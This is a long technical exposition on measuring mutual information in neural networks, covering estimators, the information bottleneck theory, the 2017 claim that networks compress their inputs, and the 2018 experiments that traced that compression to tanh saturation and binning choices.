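The inner sum is a soft count of the inputs whose activity is close to that of input i. An input with identical activity counts as 1, and the count falls to almost 0 for inputs with distant activity. If, for every input, n inputs, including itself, have the same activity and all others are far away, the formula gives log₂(N/n). For 512 inputs in four tight, equal clusters, n is 128 and the result is log₂(512/128), or 2 bits.

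The lower bound has the same form, with 8σ² in place of 2σ². Both bounds follow from Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a logarithm to the logarithm of an average. The exponent in the upper bound is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two Gaussians, the average log-ratio of their densities, and the exponent in the lower bound is the Bhattacharyya distance, which depends on how much they overlap. Replacing 2σ² with 8σ² is the same as doubling σ, so the true information at one noise level lies between the upper-bound formula's values at that level and at twice that level. For the same reason, each lower bound in the table equals the upper bound at half the distance.

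Kolchinsky and Tracey proved that the two bounds meet when the points form tight, well-separated clusters, when all points coincide, or when all lie far apart. The bounds are looser between these cases. They compared the bounds with simulated entropy values for mixtures of 100 Gaussians in up to 60 dimensions, and the bounds stayed close to the true entropy throughout. An older method, which evaluates the density only at the centres of the Gaussians, falls below the upper bound by exactly d/2 nats, or 43 bits in 60 dimensions. This constant difference doesn't matter when the goal is only to maximise entropy, but it would make a reported value in bits badly wrong.

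The approach is often called kernel density estimation, though it involves less estimation here than the name suggests. Ordinarily, an analyst has samples from an unknown smooth distribution and estimates that distribution by placing a Gaussian bump, the kernel, on each sample. The shape and width of the bumps are then approximations. In the network calculation, the inputs are a fixed list, each with probability 1/N, and the analyst chooses Gaussian noise. Input i therefore produces activities with a Gaussian distribution centred on hᵢ, and the distribution of T is exactly the average of the N Gaussians. The only remaining error is the gap between the bounds and the true value.

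If the list is a sample from a larger population, such as all possible handwritten digits, the mixture is only an estimate again, and it becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions grows. When Saxe and colleagues used the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they restricted three of the four hidden layers to 20 neurons to keep the estimates reliable.

To estimate I(T;Y), the information about the label, one applies the same formula to all inputs, then to the inputs of each label separately, and subtracts the weighted average of the per-label results from the result for all inputs. Both terms are upper bounds, so the estimate may be too high or too low.

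### Nearest neighbours

Neighbour methods assume no noise level and no fixed bins. If the k-th nearest neighbour of a point is very close, the density there must be high. More precisely, a ball that reaches to the k-th neighbour holds about k of the N points, so the density is roughly k/N divided by the ball's volume. Averaging the negative logarithm gives an estimate of the entropy in nats:

H(T) ≈ ψ(N) − ψ(k) + ln c_d + (d/N) Σᵢ ln εᵢ.

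Here εᵢ is twice the distance from point i to its k-th nearest neighbour, c_d is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of diameter 1, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The only approximation is treating the density as constant within each ball.

One could estimate H(X), H(T) and the joint entropy in this way and combine them, but the balls would have different sizes and their errors would not cancel. Kraskov and colleagues therefore fix the scale once. For each pair of an input and its activity, they find the distance to the k-th nearest pair, taking the larger of the distance in X and the distance in T. Then they count how many inputs lie within that distance in X alone, n_X, and how many activities in T alone, n_T. The estimate in nats is

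I(X;T) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_X + 1) + ψ(n_T + 1)].

If X and T are independent, the share of pairs close in both respects is about the product of the separate shares, k/N ≈ (n_X/N)(n_T/N), and the terms cancel. If T depends on X, more pairs are close in both than that, and the estimate is positive. Kraskov and colleagues found in simulations that the average estimate for independent variables was zero within statistical error for every distribution they tried, but they had no proof. They recommended a k of 2 to 4, since a small k gives noisier estimates and a large one blurs detail. *Evaluation of Mutual Information Estimators for Time Series* (2009) likens a large k to a small number of bins.

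In many dimensions the balls are no longer small, so the density may vary enormously within each one instead of staying roughly constant. The typical distance to a neighbour shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many samples, or about a thousand times as many for ten neurons.

Mutual information between strongly dependent variables is hard to estimate even when each variable is a single number. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, proved that the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the true information. The main step of the proof is that, in a second version of the formula by Kraskov and colleagues, neither count can fall below k, so an estimate from N samples cannot exceed about log₂ N bits. An accurate estimate of 10 bits therefore takes at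 least roughly a thousand samples, and 20 bits takes at least roughly a million. In simulations, the number needed was higher than this bound and grew at the same exponential rate.

Their example is a variable X spread evenly between 0 and 1, with T equal to X plus uniform noise of small width η. The mutual information between X and T is about log₂(1/η) bits. As η shrinks, the points concentrate along a thin diagonal line, but the standard formula relies on them filling a whole rectangle around each point. Gao and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a tilted rectangle to the neighbours, so the method relies on the data being locally straight instead of on constant density. With 5,000 samples, the corrected estimate kept rising as the noise fell, after the standard one had reached its ceiling.

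*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) extends the log₂ N limit to every estimator that makes no assumptions about the distribution. It also reports that neighbour methods were more accurate than several trained estimators on low-dimensional data and needed much less computation. On image features compressed to 16 numbers, the method of Kraskov and colleagues was within 0.01 nats of the true value. With 512 features, or with raw images, it did not finish within the time limit. The 2009 comparison, however, had repeated a recommendation to use it for high-dimensional data.

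For a deterministic layer with continuous inputs, the corrected estimator of Gao and colleagues would be more accurate and would give ever larger values, because the true information is infinite. Saxe and colleagues instead applied the entropy formula to the activity alone. They reasoned that if the noise Z is the same for every input X, the entropy H(T) of the noisy activity T differs from I(X;T) only by the constant H(Z), so the two fall together. But they included no noise in the calculation, and the entropy of noiseless activity in d units drops by d bits whenever all activities halve, even if the inputs remain well separated.

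Ties also need attention, since the logarithm of a zero distance is minus infinity. Saxe and colleagues added 10⁻¹⁶ to every distance, but each tied input then contributes about −53 bits per neuron to the average. In a ten-neuron layer, 1% of tied inputs lowers the entropy estimate by roughly 5 bits.

### A better estimate or a different quantity

According to Kraskov and colleagues, if X and T have a proper joint density, the binned estimate approaches the true mutual information as the number of samples goes to infinity and the bin width then goes to zero. In that case, the bin width is a setting of the estimator, and its effect fades with enough data. In a deterministic layer with continuous inputs, X and T have no such density because X determines T, so the bin width remains part of the definition of what is being measured.

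If two equally likely inputs produce activities 0.63 apart and the noise variance is 0.1, the pairwise bounds place the mutual information between 0.32 and 0.82 bits. A longer calculation gives a better estimate of the same quantity, 0.49 bits. With the variance lowered to 0.01, an equally exact calculation gives almost 1 bit for the same two activities.

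## The claim that networks compress their inputs, 2015 to 2017

The best-known claim about information in deep networks depends on the choice to divide the range of each tanh neuron into 30 equal bins. The theory behind the claim is older and does not use bins. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) started from a problem in data compression. A recording of speech takes far more bits than a transcript, so someone who wants only the words could discard most of the recording. The standard theory of lossy compression gives the number of bits needed for a given level of distortion. But an engineer first has to define distortion, and for speech nobody knows exactly which features of the sound matter.

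Tishby and colleagues defined the relevant part of an input X as the part that helps to predict a second variable, Y. If X is a recording of speech and Y is its transcript, the relevant part is whatever helps to predict the words. A different part is relevant if Y is the speaker's identity.

### The information bottleneck

A good summary T of X carries many bits about Y and few about X. The information bottleneck method looks for the T that minimises

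I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

T can assign summaries to inputs in any way, including at random, so that the same input can get different summaries on different occasions. The number β sets how many extra bits about X one extra bit about Y justifies keeping. At β = 0, the best T gives every input the same summary and carries no information about X or Y. As β grows, the best T can distinguish inputs more finely.

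Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, a, b, c and d. The label is "cat" with probability 0.9 for a and b, and with probability 0.1 for c and d. A T that distinguishes all four inputs carries 2 bits about X and 0.53 bits about the label. A T that records only the pair (a or b, c or d) carries 1 bit about X and still 0.53 bits about the label, so this second T is better at every β above zero. When β is below about 1.56, the best T lumps all four inputs together. Above that, the best T is a noisy record of the pair, which becomes more reliable as β rises.

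The best T for each β gives one point on a chart of I(T;Y) against I(X;T), and these points form the bottleneck curve. No summary can lie above this curve, and its slope at each point is 1/β. In the example, the curve starts at the origin with a slope of 0.64, reaches 0.53 bits about the label at 1 bit about X, and is flat after that.

A summary T of the input X is sufficient if it keeps all the information X contains about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). The coarsest such summary is called a minimal sufficient statistic. Useful exact summaries of this kind exist only for special distributions. The information bottleneck relaxes this definition by letting T be random and keep only part of the information about Y.

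Tishby and colleagues also showed that the best T satisfies

p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z(x,β)] exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the label probabilities for the input and those for the summary. An input therefore tends to go to a summary that predicts similar labels, and two inputs with the same label probabilities get the same treatment however different they look. The right-hand side itself depends on the assignment, so an algorithm has to start from a guess and update it repeatedly. It converges, though not always to the best solution. For complicated distributions, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy write, solving the problem seems impossible even numerically.

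### Layers as points in a plane

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied the method to neural networks. Each layer is a summary of the input, so its values of I(X;T) and I(T;Y) give it a point on the chart, which they called the information plane. A network's layers form a series of points from the first layer at the upper right towards the output at the lower left. Any layer below the bottleneck curve keeps more information about the input than it needs for the amount of information it holds about the label.

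Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that compression is "necessary for generalization", meaning good performance on examples that the network did not see in training. They relied on a bound that Shamir, Sabato and Tishby had published in 2010. If T has K possible states and there are N training examples, the label information measured on those examples can exceed the true value by an amount of order K/√N, for a fixed number of labels. Tishby and Zaslavsky replaced K with 2^I(X;T), the effective number of states. Each extra bit that T carries about the input then doubles the possible error, and offsetting this takes four times as many training examples.

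The bound supports a weaker conclusion, that a layer with few effective states will have a small error. A layer with many may still generalise well, though the bound doesn't guarantee it.

The 2015 paper sketched the path that the layers of a trained network might follow but reported no experiments. Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to believe that existing training algorithms would reach the best point for a finite sample, and they thought getting closer to the curve would require random mappings between layers. But two years later, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that standard training brought deterministic networks very close to the curve.

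### A task small enough to enumerate

They chose a task for which every probability is known. Each input consists of 12 binary digits, which represent 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns. To label a pattern, they calculated a number that stays the same when the sphere is rotated and compared it with a threshold that splits the patterns about evenly. They softened the rule slightly, so that patterns near the threshold have uncertain labels. The input carries about 0.99 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1.

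Rotations sort the patterns into 64 groups, and all patterns in a group have the same label probabilities. A layer that recorded only the group could discard at least 6 of its 12 bits about the input and keep all 0.99 bits about the label. A single bit giving the more likely label would keep nearly all of those 0.99 bits.

The networks were tiny even for 2017. In one version the layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, each layer fully connected to the one before. The hidden layers used tanh, the output used a similar S-shaped function, and training included no penalty for complexity. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks in each condition, each with its own random starting weights and random selection of training patterns. The selections contained 5%, 45% or 85% of the patterns (about 205, 1,843 or 3,482), and training lasted up to 10,000 epochs.

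They measured information by running all 4,096 patterns through the network and sorting each neuron's activity into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. They then calculated I(X;T) and I(T;Y) from the binned activity and the known label probabilities. Because I(T;Y) covers all the patterns, it reflects how well a layer's information about the label generalises, not only how well the network fits its training patterns.

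### A short fitting phase and a long compression phase

With random starting weights, the first layers kept most of the information about both the input and the label, while the deeper layers lost much of it. During the fitting phase, which lasted the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label, as expected, because the training objective rewards correct predictions.

I(X;T) then fell for the remaining thousands of epochs, bending the paths in the information plane to the left, although nothing in the training objective explicitly rewarded this. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this the compression phase and considered its discovery and explanation their main result. They plotted averages because the 50 networks followed very similar paths and ended at nearby points.

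Layers near the output compressed first, and earlier layers followed. The first hidden layer, with 12 neurons, stayed in the upper right corner and lost no information about either the input or the label. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all hidden layers eventually compress if training continues long enough.

The effect of compression on label information depended on the amount of training data. When networks trained on 85% of the patterns, the layers mostly gained label information as they compressed. With 5%, the fitting phase looked much the same, but the compression phase then removed a significant part of the label information. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby described this as overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training sample, and attributed it largely to compression. They noted that stopping training early can prevent it.

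This result is hard to reconcile with their belief that compression is "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. Both sets of networks compressed their inputs, so a fall in I(X;T) alone is not enough to tell whether a network is discarding irrelevant details or ones it needs.

They also tested whether the trained layers were optimal summaries. For each layer, they put the label probabilities for every binned state into the bottleneck equation, which gives the best assignment of inputs to states at any β. They then found the β at which this assignment was closest to the layer's own. Five layers were very close to the bottleneck curve, and the curve's slope at each point matched the β found for that layer. Deeper layers had lower β, meaning they gave up more label information for compression.

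### From random diffusion to generalisation

To explain the compression phase, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked at the gradients, the weight changes that stochastic gradient descent calculates from each small batch of examples. Early in training, the average gradient was much larger than the variation between batches, so the weights moved steadily in one direction, which they called drift. Near epoch 350, the variation became much larger than the average. They called this phase diffusion, after the random motion of particles in a fluid. It began at about the epoch where the paths in the information plane bent to the left.

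Their argument from diffusion to compression has four steps:

1. Once the training error is small, the gradients are mostly noise, so the weights wander at random among settings that keep the error small.
2. Physicists describe such motion with the Fokker-Planck equation. In the long run, it leads to the distribution of weights with the highest entropy that the limit on the training error allows.
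3. High entropy in the weights maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains when a layer's activity is known.
4. H(X) is fixed, so the information about the input falls to a minimum.

In their account, the layers then keep little more than what the label requires, and this is why the network generalises.

The third step is the weakest. The entropy of the weights describes how widely the weights can vary while the training error stays small, whereas H(X|T) describes how many inputs share an activity in a single network with fixed weights. The paper doesn't derive a connection between them and refers to a rigorous analysis elsewhere. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that the paper has no rigorous support for this explanation. Also, the true I(X;T) in a tanh network stays at 12 bits for almost any weights, so diffusion could at most reduce the binned value.

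The paper also mentions that the weights grew significantly during training. As the earlier single-neuron calculation shows, growing weights can lower the binned information of a tanh neuron without any randomness. Critics tested this alternative explanation the following year.

Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), adds some evidence for the link between compression and the gradients. When the batch size changed, the time at which compression started varied roughly linearly with the time at which the gradients changed. However, both events might result from the training error levelling off.

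The thesis also includes a later bound, worked out with Amichai Painsky and Tishby, that makes the link to generalisation more precise. With probability 1 − δ, the difference between a network's loss on N training examples and its expected loss satisfies

(difference)² ≤ [2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)] / (2N).

When the first term dominates, removing M bits of information about the input tightens the bound as much as multiplying the number of examples by 2^M. The theorem assumes inputs with very many dimensions, so the small task can only illustrate the bound's scale. With 3,482 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound allows a difference of up to 0.77 at 12 bits and 0.10 at 6 bits.

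In the thesis, Shwartz-Ziv acknowledges that the network learns its layers from the same examples, which can cause considerable overfitting, but argues that the diffusion phase prevents this. The explanation of generalisation therefore still depends on the diffusion argument.

### Why depth should help

Diffusion was also proposed as the reason networks with many layers train faster. In simple diffusion, entropy grows with the logarithm of time, so compressing a layer by an amount Δ takes a number of steps proportional to exp(Δ), leaving out a constant that sets the unit of Δ. If each layer starts from the already compressed layer before it, it has to add only part of the total compression. Compressing by 8 units at once takes about 3,000 steps, while four layers that compress by 2 units each take about 30 steps in all.

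Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared networks with one to six hidden layers, trained on 80% of the patterns. With one hidden layer, the network still held little information about the label after 10,000 epochs. With six, the output layer had all the relevant information within 400 epochs. But epoch 400 is just after the gradients changed in the main experiment. If the timing was similar here, most of the gain came during the fitting phase, so faster diffusion can't explain it.

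They also concluded that, because the weights wander randomly, many very different networks end at the same point in the information plane and perform about equally well, so trying to interpret single weights or neurons in them "can be meaningless".

### How far the claim reached

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested whether their findings were general by repeating the analysis on a rule without spherical symmetry, and they found the same two phases. On a larger problem, the handwritten digits of MNIST, they examined only the gradients and did not measure mutual information, which would have required better estimators for large networks. The gradients again changed from drift to diffusion, and they argued that this was enough for compression to occur.

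They concluded that if the findings hold for general networks and tasks, compression and convergence to the bottleneck curve can explain the success of deep learning. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017) was less cautious, saying that the idea was helping to explain the puzzling success of AI and might also explain how human brains learn. Researchers have since revived the compression claim for large language models.

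### Noise in the labels, bins in the layers

The 2017 paper's section on "the crucial role of noise" is about noise in the labels. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby wanted to address the problem, mentioned earlier, that a simple rule and a very complicated one can have the same mutual information. They made the labels slightly random, with more uncertainty near the boundary between the classes. The label probabilities then indicate how far each input lies from the boundary, and so give some information about the shape of the rule.

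This does not change the true I(X;T), which is still 12 bits, so the measured value can fall only because of the binning. Binning also limits the measured value from the start in the narrowest layers. A layer of two neurons has 30 × 30 = 900 cells, so its binned information cannot exceed 9.8 bits even if every input pattern produces a different activity.

The measurements covered every possible input, and the label probabilities are known, so both coordinates in the information plane are exact for the chosen bins, with no error from limited sampling. The training samples of 5%, 45% and 85% affected only what the networks learned. The falling curves therefore reflect a real change in the networks, with more patterns falling into the same cells of the grid as training went on. For example, the measured information would fall from 12 bits to 6 if 64 patterns came to share each occupied cell.

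The width of the bins affects both whether such a change counts as compression and how closely the layers match the bottleneck curve. With the much narrower bins that Goldfeld and colleagues later tried, the hidden layers stay at about 12 bits of information about the input and therefore keep all 0.99 bits about the label. The bottleneck curve reaches 0.99 bits about the label with no more than 6 bits about the input, because knowing which of the 64 groups an input belongs to gives all the information the input has about the label. The layers would therefore lie at least 6 bits to the right of the curve.

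## The 2018 challenge: compression traced to the activation function and the bins

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed in 2017 that networks pass through a fitting phase and then a compression phase, that compression makes them generalise well, and that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes the compression. Saxe and colleagues tested all three claims in an ICLR 2018 paper and concluded that none of them holds in general. They attributed the falling mutual information curves mainly to the tanh activation function. In an extended version from 2019, they added that the claims reflect assumptions made to get a finite value for mutual information.

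### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Saxe and colleagues first repeated the original experiment with code that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby supplied. With tanh neurons and 30 bins, information about the input again rose and then fell. They then changed the hidden neurons to ReLU, kept the S-shaped output neurons, and divided the full range of activity into 100 bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and only the output layer compressed. Both networks did well on test patterns.

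To check whether the result held beyond a tiny network, they trained larger ones on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons. This time they used the pairwise-distance bounds, with a noise variance of 0.1. The tanh layers compressed, but in the ReLU network only the output layer did. The results for each network come from a single training run because the calculation required a lot of computation.

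On the original task, the same bounds, averaged over 50 runs, again showed compression in the tanh layers but not in the ReLU layers, though the compression was milder than with bins. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), flattens at both ends like tanh but more slowly, and its layers compressed modestly. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smoothed ReLU, and its layers did not compress. A nearest-neighbour estimate of the layer's entropy also fell during training in several tanh layers but in none of the ReLU layers.

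Because three methods agree, the result is unlikely to come from a fault in any one estimator. But all three measure distances between activities on a scale that stays fixed during training, and their agreement can't test that shared assumption. The experiments do show that the two-phase pattern is not a general property of deep networks measured in this way. They don't refute it for tanh networks, and later researchers found compression in some ReLU networks with other estimators.

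### One neuron with a growing weight

The single tanh neuron described earlier explains the contrast. For a Gaussian input X with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight w, the exact calculation with 30 bins gives these values:

| Weight w | Share of inputs in the two end bins | I(X;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 |
| 50 | 97% | 1.3 |

At w = 0.1 the activity stays close to zero and occupies only a few bins. At w = 1 it spreads almost evenly over all 30 bins, and I(X;T) nearly reaches its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. Larger weights saturate the neuron, and T then indicates little more than the sign of X. A steadily growing weight therefore produces a fitting phase and then a compression phase in I(X;T) without learning, labels or randomness.

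For a ReLU neuron, half of the inputs give an activity of zero and share a bin. The activities for the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows, and if the bins have a fixed width, each doubling of the weight adds about half a bit to the measured information. Larger weights therefore raise the measured information in a ReLU neuron, whereas they lower it in a saturated tanh neuron.

Saxe and colleagues found that weights grew in all the real networks they checked. They argue that this growth is practically unavoidable with tanh. The tanh curve is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights can compute only linear functions and must enlarge some weights to learn anything more complicated. Histograms of activity also showed the last three layers of the tanh network saturating during training, while the nonzero activities in the ReLU network kept dispersing.

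Saturation offers another explanation for the slow training that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had observed during compression. Small changes to a saturated neuron's weights barely affect the output, so the gradients for those weights are small.

### Moving the bin edges

If saturation lowers the information because many inputs share the end bins, finer bins at the ends should remove the effect. Saxe and colleagues tested this on the full tanh network using the bin edges they had tried on one neuron, which were spaced evenly along the weighted sum and then passed through tanh. With these bins, most layers no longer showed compression.

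These edges also bias the measurement. They run from −50 to 50 along the weighted sum, so if there are 30 of them, neighbouring edges are about 3.4 apart. A neuron with w = 1 would then put 92% of its inputs in the central bin and start with only 0.5 bits, so its measured information could rise much further than it could fall. The experiment still damages the two-phase claim, because only the analyst's edges had changed, not the network or its training.

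With bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, most layers' mutual information with the input stayed at 12 bits throughout training. It fell only in the smallest layers near the output, at the very end of training, when saturation was so strong that the computer rounded different activities to the same number.

In his thesis, Shwartz-Ziv replies that the variables are continuous quantities stored on a machine of finite precision, so in practice they are already binned. That is true, but the compression phase almost disappears when the machine's own bins are used to measure the information.

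Shwartz-Ziv's objection to the ReLU experiment is stronger. Saxe and colleagues used one bin width and one noise level throughout, although activities vary enormously between layers and over training. Shwartz-Ziv argues that a fixed scale mixes unrelated factors and that the analyst should adapt the scale to each layer at each epoch. The single ReLU neuron supports this, because doubling its weight changes only the scale of its activity but raises the fixed-bin estimate by half a bit. The estimate would stay the same if the bins widened in proportion to the activity.

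The rising ReLU curves are therefore as much a product of the measurement as the falling tanh curves, so they are weaker evidence that ReLU networks keep more and more of the input. This does not restore the 2017 claim, because a result that reverses when the analyst rescales the bins depends on the measurement as well as the network.

### The same function with different information

The earlier calculation for a linear neuron showed that networks that compute the same function can differ in measured information, because one layer can cancel a change of scale in the layer before. In the general version, Saxe and colleagues divide the first neuron's weight, w, by a number c and multiply the next neuron's weight by c.

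For the measurement, add Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to the first neuron's activity. If X has a standard deviation of 1, the information is

I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/c²).

With w = 3, this gives 1.66 bits for c = 1, 0.50 bits for c = 3 and 0.06 bits for c = 10. (The formula in the paper omits the factor of ½, which doubles the values but doesn't affect the argument.) If the information fell from 1.66 to 0.06 bits during training, an analyst might call it strong compression, even though the network's predictions would not have changed.

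The example casts doubt on the link between compression and generalisation. It also undermines comparisons between networks of different designs in the information plane, because these comparisons depend on how each network scales its hidden activity.

Similar arithmetic shows how the data processing inequality fails. If the first neuron copies X and the second multiplies that copy by 10, then with unit noise added to each activity for the analysis, the first neuron carries 0.5 bits about X and the second carries 3.3 bits. The second neuron appears to gain information because it computed 10X from the first neuron's activity before any noise was added, and the noise the analyst then added to its output is small compared with 10X.

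If the network itself contained the noise, the second neuron would receive X + Z₁, where Z₁ is the noise in the first, and its activity would be 10X + 10Z₁ + Z₂. The second neuron would amplify the first neuron's noise along with the signal, so the information would be just under 0.5 bits, as the inequality requires. Bins behave like noise added only for the measurement, because the next layer computes from the exact activity, not the binned value. In the network with relocated bin edges, Saxe and colleagues found deeper layers with more measured information than earlier ones.

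### A theorem on infinite information

Saxe and colleagues noted that without bins or noise, the mutual information is generally infinite when inputs vary continuously. Their argument assumes that a layer's activity has a continuous distribution, but often it doesn't. ReLU neurons output exactly zero for a range of inputs, and when a layer has more neurons than the input has dimensions, its activity lies on a lower-dimensional surface.

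Amjad and Geiger proved a theorem that doesn't need this assumption. It requires at least part of the input distribution to have a smooth enough density. The activation function must either have a continuous, positive slope everywhere, as tanh does, or never shrink or stretch distances by more than fixed factors. Leaky ReLU meets the second condition because it multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of setting them to zero. Under these conditions, randomly drawn weights make I(X;T) infinite in every layer with probability one. Ordinary ReLU meets neither condition on the activation function because it is flat for negative sums.

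They conclude that estimating the information from data makes no sense in these cases, because estimators are valid only if the true value is finite. The result reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the network. They also considered training a network by minimising the bottleneck objective directly. With continuous inputs, the objective is infinite for almost all weights. With a finite dataset, it changes only in sudden steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the training algorithm no direction.

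Shwartz-Ziv answers that researchers had already dealt with infinite information, either by training networks that contain noise or by adding noise only for the measurement. But adding noise only for the measurement makes the result depend on scale, as the rescaling example shows.

### Generalisation with and without compression

Saturation is not the only way a layer could lose information. Its neurons could become copies of one another, or the network could learn to ignore parts of the input. A single neuron with a single input can do neither, so Saxe and colleagues turned to linear networks, whose neurons pass on their weighted sums unchanged. These networks have no saturation, and with Gaussian inputs and added Gaussian noise the information has an exact formula. For noise with a variance of 1,

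I(X;T) = Σₖ ½ log₂(1 + sₖ²),

where sₖ² is the variance of the layer's activity in each of its independent directions. Two independent neurons with a variance of 1 carry 1 bit together, for example, while two identical ones carry 0.79.

A "teacher" network creates the task by computing a weighted sum of 100 inputs and adding noise as strong as the signal. A "student" network with 100 hidden neurons learns from the teacher's examples. Because the teacher's rule is known, the student's true error on new examples is also known.

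In one experiment the student generalised well, with minimal overtraining, and its information about the input rose without a compression phase. In another, the student overfitted badly and lost information about the label, but again did not compress the input. The two students therefore moved in much the same way along the horizontal axis of the information plane, although they generalised very differently.

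Saxe and colleagues also trained tanh networks on only 30% of the patterns of the 2017 task. These networks overfitted moderately, yet compressed substantially. Together the experiments cover all four combinations:

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compression phase | tanh network in the original setting | tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns |
| No compression phase | ReLU network; linear student with little overtraining | linear student with heavy overtraining |

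Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already seen their own networks compress and overfit when trained on 5% of the patterns. The new cases are the networks that generalised without compressing. They refute the claim that I(X;T), measured with a fixed bin width or noise level, must fall for a network to generalise, but not the weaker claim that compression tends to help.

The later replies defend roughly the weaker claim. Shwartz-Ziv calls the linear network a toy example and cites other researchers' finding that networks with more compression in the last layer were more accurate. The reply also cites the bound in which removing one bit from I(X;T) has the same effect as doubling the number of training examples. But a correlation allows exceptions, and the bound doesn't rule out good performance at a high I(X;T).

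The earlier bounds also treat the layer as fixed in advance, although the network learns it from the same examples. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves a bound that covers learned layers. This bound depends on the simplicity of both the layer's activity and the function that computes that activity from the input. A low I(X;T) can therefore contribute to a guarantee of generalisation, but it isn't sufficient by itself for a learned layer.

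Saxe and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their linear experiments. All the inputs had the same variance, and the teacher's weights were independent of each other, so no direction in the input was special. In real data, the inputs that vary most may also be the most relevant, but Saxe and colleagues did not investigate that case.

### Training without randomness

Saxe and colleagues tested whether diffusion causes compression by training networks with and without randomness in the weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent updated the weights after each randomly chosen example. Full-batch gradient descent averaged the gradient over the whole training set before each update, so training was deterministic once the starting weights were set. The tanh networks compressed robustly with both methods, while the ReLU networks did not compress with either. Linear networks also behaved much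 the same under both methods.

This is the cleanest result in the paper because the network and the bins are the same in both conditions. Randomness in the updates is therefore not needed to produce the falling curves, whether or not the bins measure mutual information well. The result is no evidence against the curves, and it is what one would expect if growing weights and saturation cause them.

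They also objected on theoretical grounds that a wide spread of weights across many training runs is no general reason to expect a high H(X|T) within any one trained network.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had offered as evidence a change in the gradients, from a large average and small variation to a small average and large variation. Saxe and colleagues found this change in every setting they examined, including the ReLU networks, which showed no compression. It even appeared in a linear network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, where the weight grew during training and compression was impossible.

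This tiny network shows why the change occurs. The weights start small and need to grow, so at first nearly all examples push them in the same direction and the average gradient is large. Near the best solution, the average gradient is close to zero by definition, but the gradients still vary across examples because a slightly larger weight would reduce the error on some and a slightly smaller one would reduce it on others. The change also appeared when the tiny network was trained with full batches and the variation was measured across examples. It happens when the error stops improving, which occurs whether or not a network compresses.

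Shwartz-Ziv does not address the full-batch experiment when answering the critics, and restates the diffusion explanation in the thesis. The batch-size finding in the thesis is only a correlation, and compression without any randomness in the updates is hard to reconcile with the claim that diffusion causes it.

### Ignoring irrelevant inputs

The intuition behind the compression theory is that a good network has to ignore inputs that are pure noise, and ignoring inputs sounds like compression. To examine this, Saxe and colleagues built a linear task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, which the teacher weighted at zero. They then measured the hidden layer's information about all the inputs together and about each group separately.

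Total information showed no compression phase. Information about the irrelevant inputs first rose and then fell, so the network did compress them, but it did so while it was still fitting the relevant inputs. A strong rise in information about the relevant inputs hid this fall in the total.

The fall in information about the irrelevant inputs doesn't necessarily mean that the network reduced its weights on them. Suppose a neuron's activity is aR + S + Z, where R is a relevant input, S is an irrelevant one and Z is noise added by the analyst, each with a variance of 1. The neuron's information about S is ½ log₂(1 + 1/(a² + 1)), which is 0.29 bits at a = 1 and 0.07 bits at a = 3. Increasing the weight on R therefore lowers the information about S, even though the weight on S hasn't changed. This measure alone can't distinguish that effect from a reduction in the weight on S.

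Either way, this result supports the original theory's claim that networks can lose information irrelevant to the task, and that losing it may help them. But here the loss did not happen in a later phase or show up as a fall in the total I(X;T).

### When the input determines the label

The 2017 experiment also reported that trained layers lie close to the bottleneck curve, with deeper layers compressing the input more and keeping less information about the label. The labels in that task were slightly random, but in many real tasks each input has exactly one correct label, so Y is a function of X. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) analyzes the curve for this case. Its results concern the theory and hold even if every mutual information is known exactly.

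A summary T can't carry more information about the label than it carries about the input, or more than H(Y), the label's entropy. When the input determines the label, the best summaries reach whichever limit is lower. The curve is then a straight line of slope 1 from the origin to a corner at H(Y) on both axes, followed by a flat line. For ten equally common digits, the corner is at 3.3 bits.

The usual way of finding the curve, minimising I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) for different values of β, fails with this shape. Every β above 1 gives the corner, where T is just the label, and every β below 1 gives a T that contains no information. The points between are never the unique solution.

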